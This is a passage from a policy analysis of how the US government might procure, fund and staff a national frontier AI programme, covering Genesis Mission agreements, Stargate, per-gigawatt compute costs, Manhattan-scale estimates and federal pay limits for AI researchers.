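The US government started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get covid-19 vaccines sooner. In July it promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, which it would pay only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine. Pfizer paid for its own research. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and then an order for about $1.5 billion of doses. The FDA authorised both vaccines that December.

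The government also paid several companies to begin manufacturing before their trials had finished. This saved months, but the public lost money on the vaccines that failed. Officials had promised up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK and up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, and neither vaccine received American authorisation.

The Pfizer order worked partly because both buyer and seller accepted the FDA as the judge of whether the product was good enough. No American agency has comparable power to certify frontier models, and the companies that signed the White House accord choose their own auditors. A government that bought AGI in advance would have to create such a judge or decide for itself whether the product was good enough.

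Government promises to buy in advance also change little for general models, which developers will train anyway because customers are already waiting. They would do more for products that few private customers want, such as a model that runs on an isolated military network, or security strong enough to keep a foreign intelligence service away from the weights.

### Agreements outside the procurement rules

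NASA's cargo agreements and the Pfizer order were both "other transactions", a legal category that Congress created for NASA in 1958 and later extended to other agencies. According to the Department of Energy's *Guide to Other Transactions* (2023), these agreements are neither contracts nor financial assistance, so they are exempt from most of the rules for both. Agencies use them to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. In June 2025 the Pentagon used one to offer OpenAI up to $200 million for prototypes of AI for national security.

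The Genesis awards illustrate the details that negotiators have to fill in. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), the department pays either for milestones or for costs as they arise, and never adds a profit margin to costs. A company must cover at least 20 percent of the cost of its research and at least half the cost of a demonstration or commercial application. The companies in a project can together receive up to about a fifth of its budget.

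The call for applications also limits the awards to research whose results scientists may publish, so the department couldn't use the awards to build a secret model.

According to the Public Contracting Institute's *Exploring OTAs* (2024), the parties may agree on any ownership terms, but agencies often insist on terms like those for federally funded university research. Under those terms, the inventor keeps the patent, and the government gets a licence for its own purposes and may require the owner to license others in certain circumstances. Some agencies have also begun to ask for continued access to background technology, meaning whatever the company had before the agreement.

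Background technology matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a company spends $2 billion of its own money on a model and then adapts it for the Pentagon under a $100 million agreement. The usual licence covers only inventions made under the agreement. If officials do not also negotiate rights to the original model, the government could have rights to the adaptation but no right to run the model it depends on.

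Flexible terms also give taxpayers less protection on very large projects. The Army used a flexible agreement called an "other transaction" with Boeing for Future Combat Systems, a network of new vehicles, drones and sensors. After criticism from Senator John McCain, the Army moved the programme to an ordinary contract, but the Pentagon still cancelled it in 2009, after spending about $18 billion.

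### Land, electricity and Stargate

The government can also lease land to AI companies. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for companies to build AI data centres on: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Developers are to pay for construction, and they keep the computers and whatever they train on them.

A government that leases land to AI developers can attach conditions to the lease. President Biden's January 2025 order on federal sites would have required developers there to meet security standards and evaluate their models' implications for national security, but President Trump revoked it that July. Such conditions work only if companies badly need the land, because a developer that dislikes them can build on a private site.

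Two planned computers at Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice and Equinox, go further than a lease. The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists them as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia, and lists another machine, Lux, as a partnership with AMD. A department official said in October 2025 that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the laboratories would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. This is a small joint venture, and its weak point is scheduling, since the parties have to agree whose work runs first when both want the whole machine.

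Stargate involved far more money but a much smaller role for government. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies said they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was also an initial funder. Trump promised to help with electricity, through emergency declarations if necessary.

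The government put no direct funding into the venture, and construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun before Trump took office. The government helped indirectly through a July 2025 tax law, which let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as chips in the year they started using it, and through officials' power to speed up permits. In September the partners named five more sites, which brought the planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts.

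A private project of this size raises the question of who would pay if it failed. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow money for chips. She withdrew the remark the same day. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Officials would find it harder to refuse a bailout during a failure, especially if the armed forces had come to depend on the company.

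### Public shareholdings

The government paid $8.9 billion for its stake in Intel, using grants that the company had won but not yet received. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. If the government held a stake in an AI developer on similar terms, the developer could release a model against the government's wishes.

Shares can give a government more power if the parties agree to special terms. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, Trump obtained a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. The government did not pay for it. A golden share in a frontier developer could give the president a veto over publishing model weights or selling the company to a foreign buyer. It would not let officials direct research, and managers could respond to a veto by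 asking for compensation.

Officials deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release would know that a delay would cut the value of the public's shares.

### The terms of the Genesis Mission Consortium

The Genesis Mission Consortium, which the Energy Department launched in February 2026, brings companies into the mission. RTI International (2026), a research institute, administers it through TechWerx, a hub the department supports. The consortium has working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics.

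In July the consortium consisted of all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Gil told FedScoop in November that the consortium had grown from about 40 organisations to around 70.

Companies mostly contribute computing power, access to models and technical help. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* gives the pledges that eleven of them made on 8 October:

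| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google | $150 million each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each |

By November, industry pledges had reached $2.5 billion. That total probably includes much of the more than $800 million that members had promised in July. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the October pledges are not cash and that the White House did not say how long the companies had to deliver them, how agencies would share them or how they were valued. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, says only that members "intend to contribute".

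Joining the consortium does not bring a grant, nor is it required to win one. The funding agreements set the rules on inventions. Teams typically keep what they invent and the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* include two sets of patent terms, standard and simplified, and let the parties treat data as open or proprietary.

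Companies also get some less visible benefits. Their engineers work beside government scientists, who learn to use their chips and software. A laboratory that has built its experiments around one company's cloud would find it expensive to leave when the free credits run out. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies are on more of the first 278 project teams than universities, laboratories or nonprofits are, although they lead only 19. The department required large teams to include a company. The biggest project has more than 20 industry partners, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

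Politics can interrupt these partnerships. Wilkinson reported that in March 2026 the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic after Trump banned the company's technology across the government. The department did not answer questions about Anthropic's role in the mission. Anthropic sued the administration, but seven months later it was among the companies pledging $150 million. A scientist whose experiment depended on Anthropic's models would have had good reason to keep a second supplier ready.

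### When bidders also advise

Officials planning an AGI project would need advice from people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for companies that would want the contracts. An adviser could steer the government towards requirements that only one company can meet, or learn the government's plans before competing companies do.

Operation Warp Speed had this problem. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had been a senior executive at GSK and a director of Moderna. He left Moderna's board and sold his Moderna shares, but he kept his GSK shares while the government was funding the vaccine from Sanofi and GSK. He worked as a contractor, which exempted him from rules that would have applied to a federal employee. His knowledge of vaccine development probably helped the programme succeed, but the public had to trust that his GSK shares did not influence him.

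Companies in the Genesis consortium can now both guide the work and compete for grants. Members lead the working groups on how to build and validate AI models, and the department plans another grant competition in 2027 with updated topics. IBM, a member, has offered up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years and is also leading a funded project, according to GovCon Wire. The department issued the call for these projects only a month after the consortium began, so members had little time to influence it, and IBM's two roles do not show that it received any favour.

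The department already has some safeguards. Applicants must list conflicts of interest so that the department can choose suitable reviewers, and no member of a team may demand that another stay out of rival bids. But these rules don't cover the stage before a competition starts, when somebody decides what to ask applicants for.

Federal rules for ordinary contracts generally stop a company that writes the specifications from supplying the product, but they do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements. An AGI project could copy these rules, but with so few frontier developers, excluding every company that gave advice might leave nobody able to do the work. The government could instead publish the advice, ask competing companies to comment on it, and pay independent experts to write the final requirements.

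### One order under two models

Suppose the government wants a frontier model for intelligence analysis and cyber defence that runs on an isolated network. Developing it costs $5 billion, and repeating a failed training run adds $1 billion. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government pays the full $5 billion and, say, a $50 million fee to the operator.

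A company working under a milestone contract might accept $2 billion from the government and cover the other $3 billion itself, because it can sell a general version of the model to other customers. The government would pay $200 million when a secure site passes inspection, $300 million when the chips are running there, $500 million when the model passes a first set of secret tests, and $1 billion when the adapted version works on the isolated network.

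| | Laboratory | Milestone contract |
|---|---|---|
| Government's cost if all goes well | $5.05 billion | $2 billion |
| Government's cost if one training run fails and the team repeats it | $6.05 billion | $2 billion |
| Government's loss if work stops before the first tests | Everything spent so far, less the value of the chips | $500 million |
| Who holds the weights | The government | The company, with a copy of the adapted version for the government |
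| Who can release the general model | The government | The company |
| Who sets limits on use | The government | Both, in the contract |
| Who decides what to train next | The government | The company |

The milestone contract is much cheaper, but the company could refuse some uses, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. It could also release the general model to the public while analysts were still learning what it could do.

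The government could pay for more control. If each month's delay cost the company $100 million in lost sales, a six-month ban on release would raise the price to about $2.6 billion. If officials wanted to keep the general model secret permanently, the company could not recover its $3 billion through sales. It would want at least $5 billion plus a profit, so the government would pay about as much as it would at the laboratory and still not own the weights.

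## What a publicly funded frontier programme would cost

The $5 billion model in the example above had an invented price. A real estimate can start from the gigawatt, the unit companies now use to measure their largest data centres. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant.

### One gigawatt for one year

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates the capital cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion. The other $14 billion pays for land, buildings, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment.

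The owner pays these sums once but uses the equipment for years, so accountants convert the price to a yearly cost with a capital recovery factor. This is the fraction of the price that the buyer must earn back each year to recover it, with interest, before the equipment wears out. In a separate model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. Applying these factors to the capital costs above gives $7.2 billion a year for hardware and $1.8 billion for everything else.

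Electricity adds much less, about $590 million a year. Epoch assumes that the chips draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other losses add 14 percent. The site then uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, at 8.34 cents each.

These three items come to $9.6 billion a year. Epoch's own total, which uses somewhat different prices and includes maintenance, staff, land, water and taxes, is $8.5 billion. The working life of the chips affects the total more than the price of electricity could. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the owner replaces the chips after three years, and about $7 billion if they last seven.

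### From one site to a yearly bill

A training run that occupied the whole site for 100 days would use about $2.3 billion of the $8.5 billion. But developers also use computing power for small test runs, artificial training data and models that they never release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI also found that final runs took less than a quarter of research computing at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A project therefore needs at least four times as much computing power as its final run, and perhaps ten times.

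The table applies these ratios to two versions of a national project. The staff numbers, pay, and allowances for security and overruns are assumed round figures.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 1 gigawatt for 100 days | 2 gigawatts for 100 days |
| Final run's share of research computing | 25% | 10% |
| Capacity in use all year | 1.1 gigawatts | 5.5 gigawatts |
| Working life of chips | 7 years | 3 years |
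| Yearly cost per gigawatt | $7 billion | $13 billion |
| Chips, buildings and electricity | $7.7 billion | $71 billion |
| Staff | $2 billion (2,000 people at $1 million) | $10 billion (5,000 people at $2 million) |
| Security and overruns | $1 billion (10%) | $20 billion (25%) |
| **Yearly bill** | **about $11 billion** | **about $100 billion** |

The low case is similar to what a leading company spent in 2025. Anthropic's costs that year were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. The industry has since grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, although part of that pays for serving customers. An $11 billion project could do serious research but would probably start behind the companies. A government that wanted to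 lead would need a budget closer to the high case.

Staff account for only a tenth of the cost in the high case, so even a large mistake about pay would not change the total much. Salaries were also a minority of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that each company spent more on computing than on everything else combined.

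A government that built its own sites would also pay most of the money early. At $44 billion per gigawatt, construction and hardware would cost about $48 billion in the low case and $241 billion in the high case, and it would spend much of that before the first large training run.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a Manhattan-sized project

The best-known estimate starts with the budgets of past national projects and calculates how much computing power similar budgets would buy today. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a project started by the US government that pooled private computing power and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

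They took $122 billion a year as the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak and $244 billion as Apollo's. The calculation for the larger budget goes as follows:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going on hardware.
2. In the first year each dollar buys 22 billion operations a second, at the price of Nvidia's H100 chip. It buys 30 percent more in each later year. After three years the project owns about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second.
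3. The chips run for 100 days and do 40 percent of the work they theoretically could.
4. The engineers use less precise numbers, which doubles the speed.

The result is a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to estimate all the AI hardware likely to be in the United States by the end of 2027. The total was equivalent to 27 million H100 chips, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two estimates and is about 500 times the training compute of Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4. An earlier Epoch report considered whether companies might reach this scale by the end of the decade.

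Berg and Ho estimated that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply this power, since companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They estimated that the plants would cost only about $8 billion, so the government could pay extra for speed. They thought it could also use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first.

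The power estimate looks too low. It assumes that chips doing 40 percent of their possible work draw only 40 percent of their maximum power, but chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity. With the 71 percent average in Epoch's newer site model, the same hardware would draw nearly 14 gigawatts, well above the planned gas capacity. The project would need servers with a maximum draw of about 17 gigawatts, which would cost around $740 billion to install at $44 billion per gigawatt.

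On the 2026 figures, a project that bought its own chips would gain less time than Berg and Ho calculated. If it spent the same share of today's GDP from 2027 to 2029, and chips kept improving by 30 percent a year, it could complete a training run of about 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2029. The trend in the older Epoch report would reach that scale hardly any later.

A project that took over private computing power would get more than Berg and Ho expected, because companies have bought so much hardware. Berg and Ho assumed an average of $230 billion a year in new hardware nationwide. Alphabet says servers and networking took about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. If Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent a similar share, the four companies would buy about $475 billion of this equipment this year, though some of it goes to other countries.

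### Comparison with past projects and private spending

US GDP was running at about $33 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, after growing at an annual rate of 6.2 percent without adjusting for inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

| | Share of GDP | Yearly amount at 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Low case | 0.03% | $11 billion |
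| High case | 0.3% | $100 billion |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $132 billion |
| All of NASA at its peak, as Berg and Ho count it | 0.8% | $264 billion |
| Four companies' planned investment in 2026 | 2.2% | $720–740 billion |

Berg and Ho used 0.8 percent because they counted everything NASA did, including work unrelated to the Moon. Congressional Research Service figures suggest a lower share even for the whole agency. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so if Apollo's funding was 0.4 percent of GDP, NASA's was about 0.6 percent. The same share of GDP today would be about $200 billion.

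In the spring, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a total of about $725 billion in 2026, and by the end of October their guidance was $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. As a share of GDP, this is more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak. The total includes warehouses and foreign data centres, so it overstates American AI investment. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts only AI-related data centres, hardware and networks in the United States. These came to about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, as much as NASA at its peak by Berg and Ho's count.

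Federal AI spending is much lower than such a programme would require. The low case would cost about twice as much each year as the Genesis Mission's $5 billion in commitments, which cover more than one budget year.

The high case would strain the whole federal research system. Federal research and development came to 0.28 percent of GDP in 2024, down from 0.62 percent in 1964, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy. This figure seems to cover research that agencies do themselves and exclude the larger sum they pay universities and companies for research. The same share of 2026 GDP would be about $92 billion, slightly less than the high case.

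### Limits that money does not remove

Microsoft had the money to invest more in 2026 than it did. Fitzgerald notes that in October it cut its plans from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers of data-centre capacity were late. A government would also have to wait behind other buyers. Google's parent alone has $924 billion in future purchase commitments for infrastructure, energy and other supplies, so factories have already promised much of their output.

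**Chips and memory.** A DX rating would not help the project at factories in Taiwan or South Korea. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, as increasingly a binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production and make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the broader category that includes it. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might itself persuade a government to start a national project, could cut off much of the hardware.

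A shortage of advanced chips limits the computing capacity of China's data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

**Grid connections.** Electricity is a small part of the yearly bill, but a site cannot operate without a connection. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that companies therefore choose places such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) says official connection queues overstate the shortage, because developers file speculative requests and ask for the same capacity in several places. A government could remove some of these requests by changing the rules, but it would still need substations.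 Transformers make up about 5 percent of a data centre's cost, according to Bernstein's figures in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, so a late transformer can hold up equipment worth many times its price.

Smaller countries would reach this limit much sooner. According to Epoch, 30 gigawatts would be about 25 percent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. A project with 17 gigawatts of servers would therefore use about half of Britain's capacity.

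**Construction time.** Companies now build the largest sites in under two years. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of a gigawatt or more would open in 2026, and that Colossus 2 was planned to reach that size within 12 months. Colossus 2 was just under a gigawatt in September. The record capacity for a single site has doubled about every ten months, and at that rate a 17-gigawatt site would open in early 2030. Splitting a training run across several sites could shorten construction but makes the run harder to coordinate. Power plants take longer to build than data centres, and plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years.

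Engineers normally test a method at moderate scale before they risk months of computing on it. Berg and Ho think this may be why GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from 2025, took longer and needed more people than expected. Buying more chips doesn't help when a team needs the result of one test to plan the next.

### Where the money would come from

Congress could appropriate the money, but the vote would be much harder than in wartime. In February 1944, when the Manhattan Project was well under way, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check", according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2026 both chambers refused a $1.2 billion request for AI and quantum science, about a ninth of the low case. An agency that buys a data centre also normally needs Congress to approve the full price before it signs the contract. Renting computing power spreads the cost over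 more budgets but leaves the machines under a company's control.

Borrowing can pay for the early construction. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, close to the $241 billion that the high case's sites would cost. The Treasury could borrow as much on better terms, but Congress would still have to authorise the spending. Congress could also set up a public corporation that issues its own bonds, as it did with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company. The authority repays its lenders by selling electricity, but a secret AGI project would have nothing to sell, so taxpayers would end up repaying its bonds.

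The government might instead requisition private computing power, although lawyers dispute whether the Defense Production Act allows this. According to an Epoch study reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, companies owned 80 percent of AI supercomputers by 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019. Requisition would be quick, because the machines already exist and have an electricity supply.

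If the government took computing capacity from private owners, it would have to pay them, because the Constitution requires fair compensation for property that the government takes. At Epoch's central estimate, providing 5.5 gigawatts costs the owners about $47 billion a year, and they would also claim for lost business. A hospital or bank that rented those machines would have to find others.

### Would public money only displace private money?

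When chip factories are already selling everything they make, a federal order gives the government chips that a company would otherwise have bought, so the country's total computing power stays the same. The same applies to turbines, transformers and electricians. This objection is strong in 2026 because companies cannot get enough deliveries and already spend several times what a Manhattan-sized programme would add.

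Ownership affects the size of the largest training run. If five developers have two gigawatts each, none of them can train a model on more than two gigawatts. A single owner could use all ten for one run, with no change in the national total. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American computing power would increase the amount available to the largest project four- or fivefold. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would make a run of a given size possible about a year sooner, even if the government added no new money.

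The gain from pooling happens only once, since the project would then grow no faster than the supply of chips. It also depends on a larger run being the best use of the machines. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, even though the supply of computing power kept growing. This suggests that companies had enough for larger runs but found better uses for it, such as running experiments or serving paying customers. Epoch expects larger runs to return, in which case pooling would be worth more.

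The government would also have to pool computers beyond those the AI developers use. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the frontier developers together used less than half. Much of the rest serves cloud customers and other businesses. Companies already move some capacity to whoever will pay most. SpaceX, for example, rents part of its data centres to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

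Private money may not stay this plentiful. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, and that the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Fitzgerald still expects the four companies to invest about a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. Epoch's August study of Anthropic also found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

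If investors did pull back, chip factories would have spare capacity and federal orders would add to the country's total computing power. Prices would probably fall too, so a government that waited for a slump could buy far more with the same budget.

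## Could government hire frontier AI researchers?

Staff make up only a tenth of the high-case budget above, so a government that could pay for the computers could also pay for the researchers. That budget assumes pay of $1 million to $2 million per person. An ordinary federal agency is not allowed to pay a scientist even a third of the lower figure.

### The pay ceiling

Most federal office staff are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. Federal law caps pay on this scale at the salary of a mid-level political appointee, $197,200 in 2026. In the Dallas area, employees in the top grade reach that cap at the eighth step, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*. Agencies can pay senior scientists more, up to limits listed in the Federal Register (2026).

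| Kind of post | Most it can pay in 2026 |
|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 |
| Senior scientific post, salary | $228,000 |
| "Critical position", unless the president approves more | $253,100 |
| Senior scientific post, salary and bonuses together | $292,300 |

The two figures for senior scientists apply only at agencies with a certified system for judging performance. The $253,100 is a cabinet secretary's salary, as listed in *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel office. By law, OPM can designate up to 800 critical positions across the government for people with very rare expertise, and the president can approve higher pay for them in writing.

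OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). A senior researcher there who received the average award and an assumed salary of $400,000 would earn $1.9 million a year. The best-paid senior scientific post in government would pay her $292,300 with every possible bonus, so she would lose about $1.6 million a year, or $3.2 million over a two-year term.

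The average is a rough guide to her pay. It includes recruiters and lawyers, who probably get less than senior researchers, but a few very large awards could pull it up. CTech, an Israeli business publication, cites another Journal report that OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of several million dollars each. Stock can also lose value before an employee can sell it.

Employees who leave also give up stock awards they have not yet earned. Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing shows $26.8 billion in employee stock costs that it has yet to record, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is about $5 million for each of its 5,300 employees, most of it spread over roughly two years. The figure is an accounting charge, and the awards aren't divided equally, but it gives some idea of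 what employees would give up by leaving for a government job.

Closing a $1.6 million pay gap for each of 1,000 senior researchers would cost $1.6 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the high case. The difficulty is political, because Congress or the president would have to approve salaries several times the president's own $400,000, and other federal scientists would notice the disparity. Congress has set a precedent by letting the Tennessee Valley Authority set salaries by comparison with private utilities. The authority's chief executive made about $10 million in 2023.

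### Ways round the ceiling

The simplest way around federal salary tables is to have a contractor employ the researchers, as at Los Alamos. But when the government reimburses a contractor's costs, it covers each employee's pay only up to a legal cap, which was about $650,000 in 2024. Agencies may make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. An AGI laboratory would need such an exception for much of its senior staff, but officials could grant it without a new law.

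A company could also staff the project under a fixed-price contract and pay its people whatever it liked. The government would then need its own experts to judge the work and would have to hire them under its pay ceiling.

Secondment, in which a company lends its employees to the government for a limited time, is complicated by the same stock awards that make these people expensive. The US Tech Force, a programme that OPM announced in December 2025, takes young technologists for up to two years and expects most of their managers to come from partner companies. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that these managers become full-time federal employees, so they may not take outside pay and must resign from their companies or go on unpaid leave. The programme expects them to keep their stock awards, but each company must decide whether to suspend the awards. If the awards stop, a manager loses perhaps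 millions of dollars. If they continue, she has a personal stake in a company that might sell to her agency, and the agency's ethics office may have to bar her from some decisions. Officials had not settled how to handle this when they extended the application deadline in January, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026).

The Tech Force is the best recent test of term appointments. Most recruits enter at grades that pay about $130,000 to $195,000 (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative*, 2025). OPM wanted 1,000 recruits, possibly by the end of March 2026. About 35,000 people expressed interest and just under 10,000 applied (Federal News Network, *First Look*, 2026). By May agencies had made 180 to 200 hires, but only ten had started work (Nextgov/FCW, *Tech Force set out to hire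 1,000 technologists last year*, 2026). In November the Tech Force reached 500 engineers, half the target (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days. Agencies could have moved faster, because the programme's hiring authority lets them skip rating and ranking applicants, but each agency still has to find the money, make the offer and bring the recruit on board. LawAI describes how this can go wrong in an older fellowship with a similar split between OPM and the agencies. Over the fellowship's last ten years, about half of the finalists OPM selected never got a federal job.

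Even fully staffed, the Tech Force would not be a frontier research team, because its recruits mostly modernise government software and help agencies use AI. Its 10,000 applications show that many young engineers will accept federal pay, but they are little evidence of whether the few hundred people who know how to run the largest training runs would.

### Clearances, nationality and place

A secret project could employ only people with security clearances. LawAI estimates that a clearance usually takes two to six months or more, and longer if investigators find complications such as foreign business ties. Agencies can issue interim clearances while the investigation continues, and they have cleared people in days when the head of the agency or the White House insisted. A national AGI project would presumably have that kind of backing.

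Citizenship is the harder problem, because only US citizens can hold a full clearance. In rare cases, foreigners can get limited access to some secrets for particular work. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, found that of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38 percent had taken their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of the Chinese graduates have since become American citizens, so the figures overstate how many people the citizenship rule would exclude. But naturalised citizens with parents or business partners in China can expect slower investigations, and some will be refused clearance.

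A project that hired only citizens would therefore lose a large part of the field, and the researchers it did hire might work less well without their foreign colleagues. Those excluded could stay at private companies, or return to their home countries and work for the rival that worries the project's founders.

The government could train more Americans, but this takes time. The first 100 doctoral students in the Genesis Mission fellowship, all at American universities, will not finish before 2031. The planned cost is up to $100 million, or about $1 million per student, if Congress provides the money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026).

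Secrecy also limits what researchers can publish. Academic careers depend on publication, so joining a secret project would be a greater sacrifice for a professor than for an engineer at a frontier developer. Frontier developers already keep their best methods secret. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose the size of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023.

Aschenbrenner expected the core researchers to move to a secure site. Many live around San Francisco with partners who have careers there, so a desert laboratory would deter some of them. The government could reduce this problem by building at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab about an hour's drive from the city.

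Some researchers would refuse to work for the government for moral reasons. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Companies have since become more willing to do military work. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025, and most leading developers now sell to the armed forces. But their researchers may be less willing than their executives, especially if they had to work for the military directly. *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began its own recruiting drive under the Tech Force in June 2026, with a name that is unlikely to persuade researchers who have moral objections.

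### The American and British AI institutes

Two governments have already tried to hire people who understand frontier models, though only to test the models. The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. That would cover the average stock award for fewer than seven OpenAI employees.

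CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the centre's parent agency has filled in since. Other staff have left, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Better pay would not have prevented most of this, and researchers considering a job there could see political appointees changing the centre's leaders and reporting lines every few months.

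Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget and has done much better at recruiting. The government set up its forerunner in 2023 with £100 million and the prime minister's personal support. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, and that year it advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, including a special allowance on top of normal civil service salaries. The top of that range is roughly $190,000, less than a senior American scientific post can pay.

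The British institute attracted good researchers even though it paid far less than AI companies. It could offer them early access to unreleased models, a say in policy and reasonably steady management. But the institute tests models that others have built, and a project to build AGI would need many more people, including specialists in large training runs, whom companies pay the most to keep.

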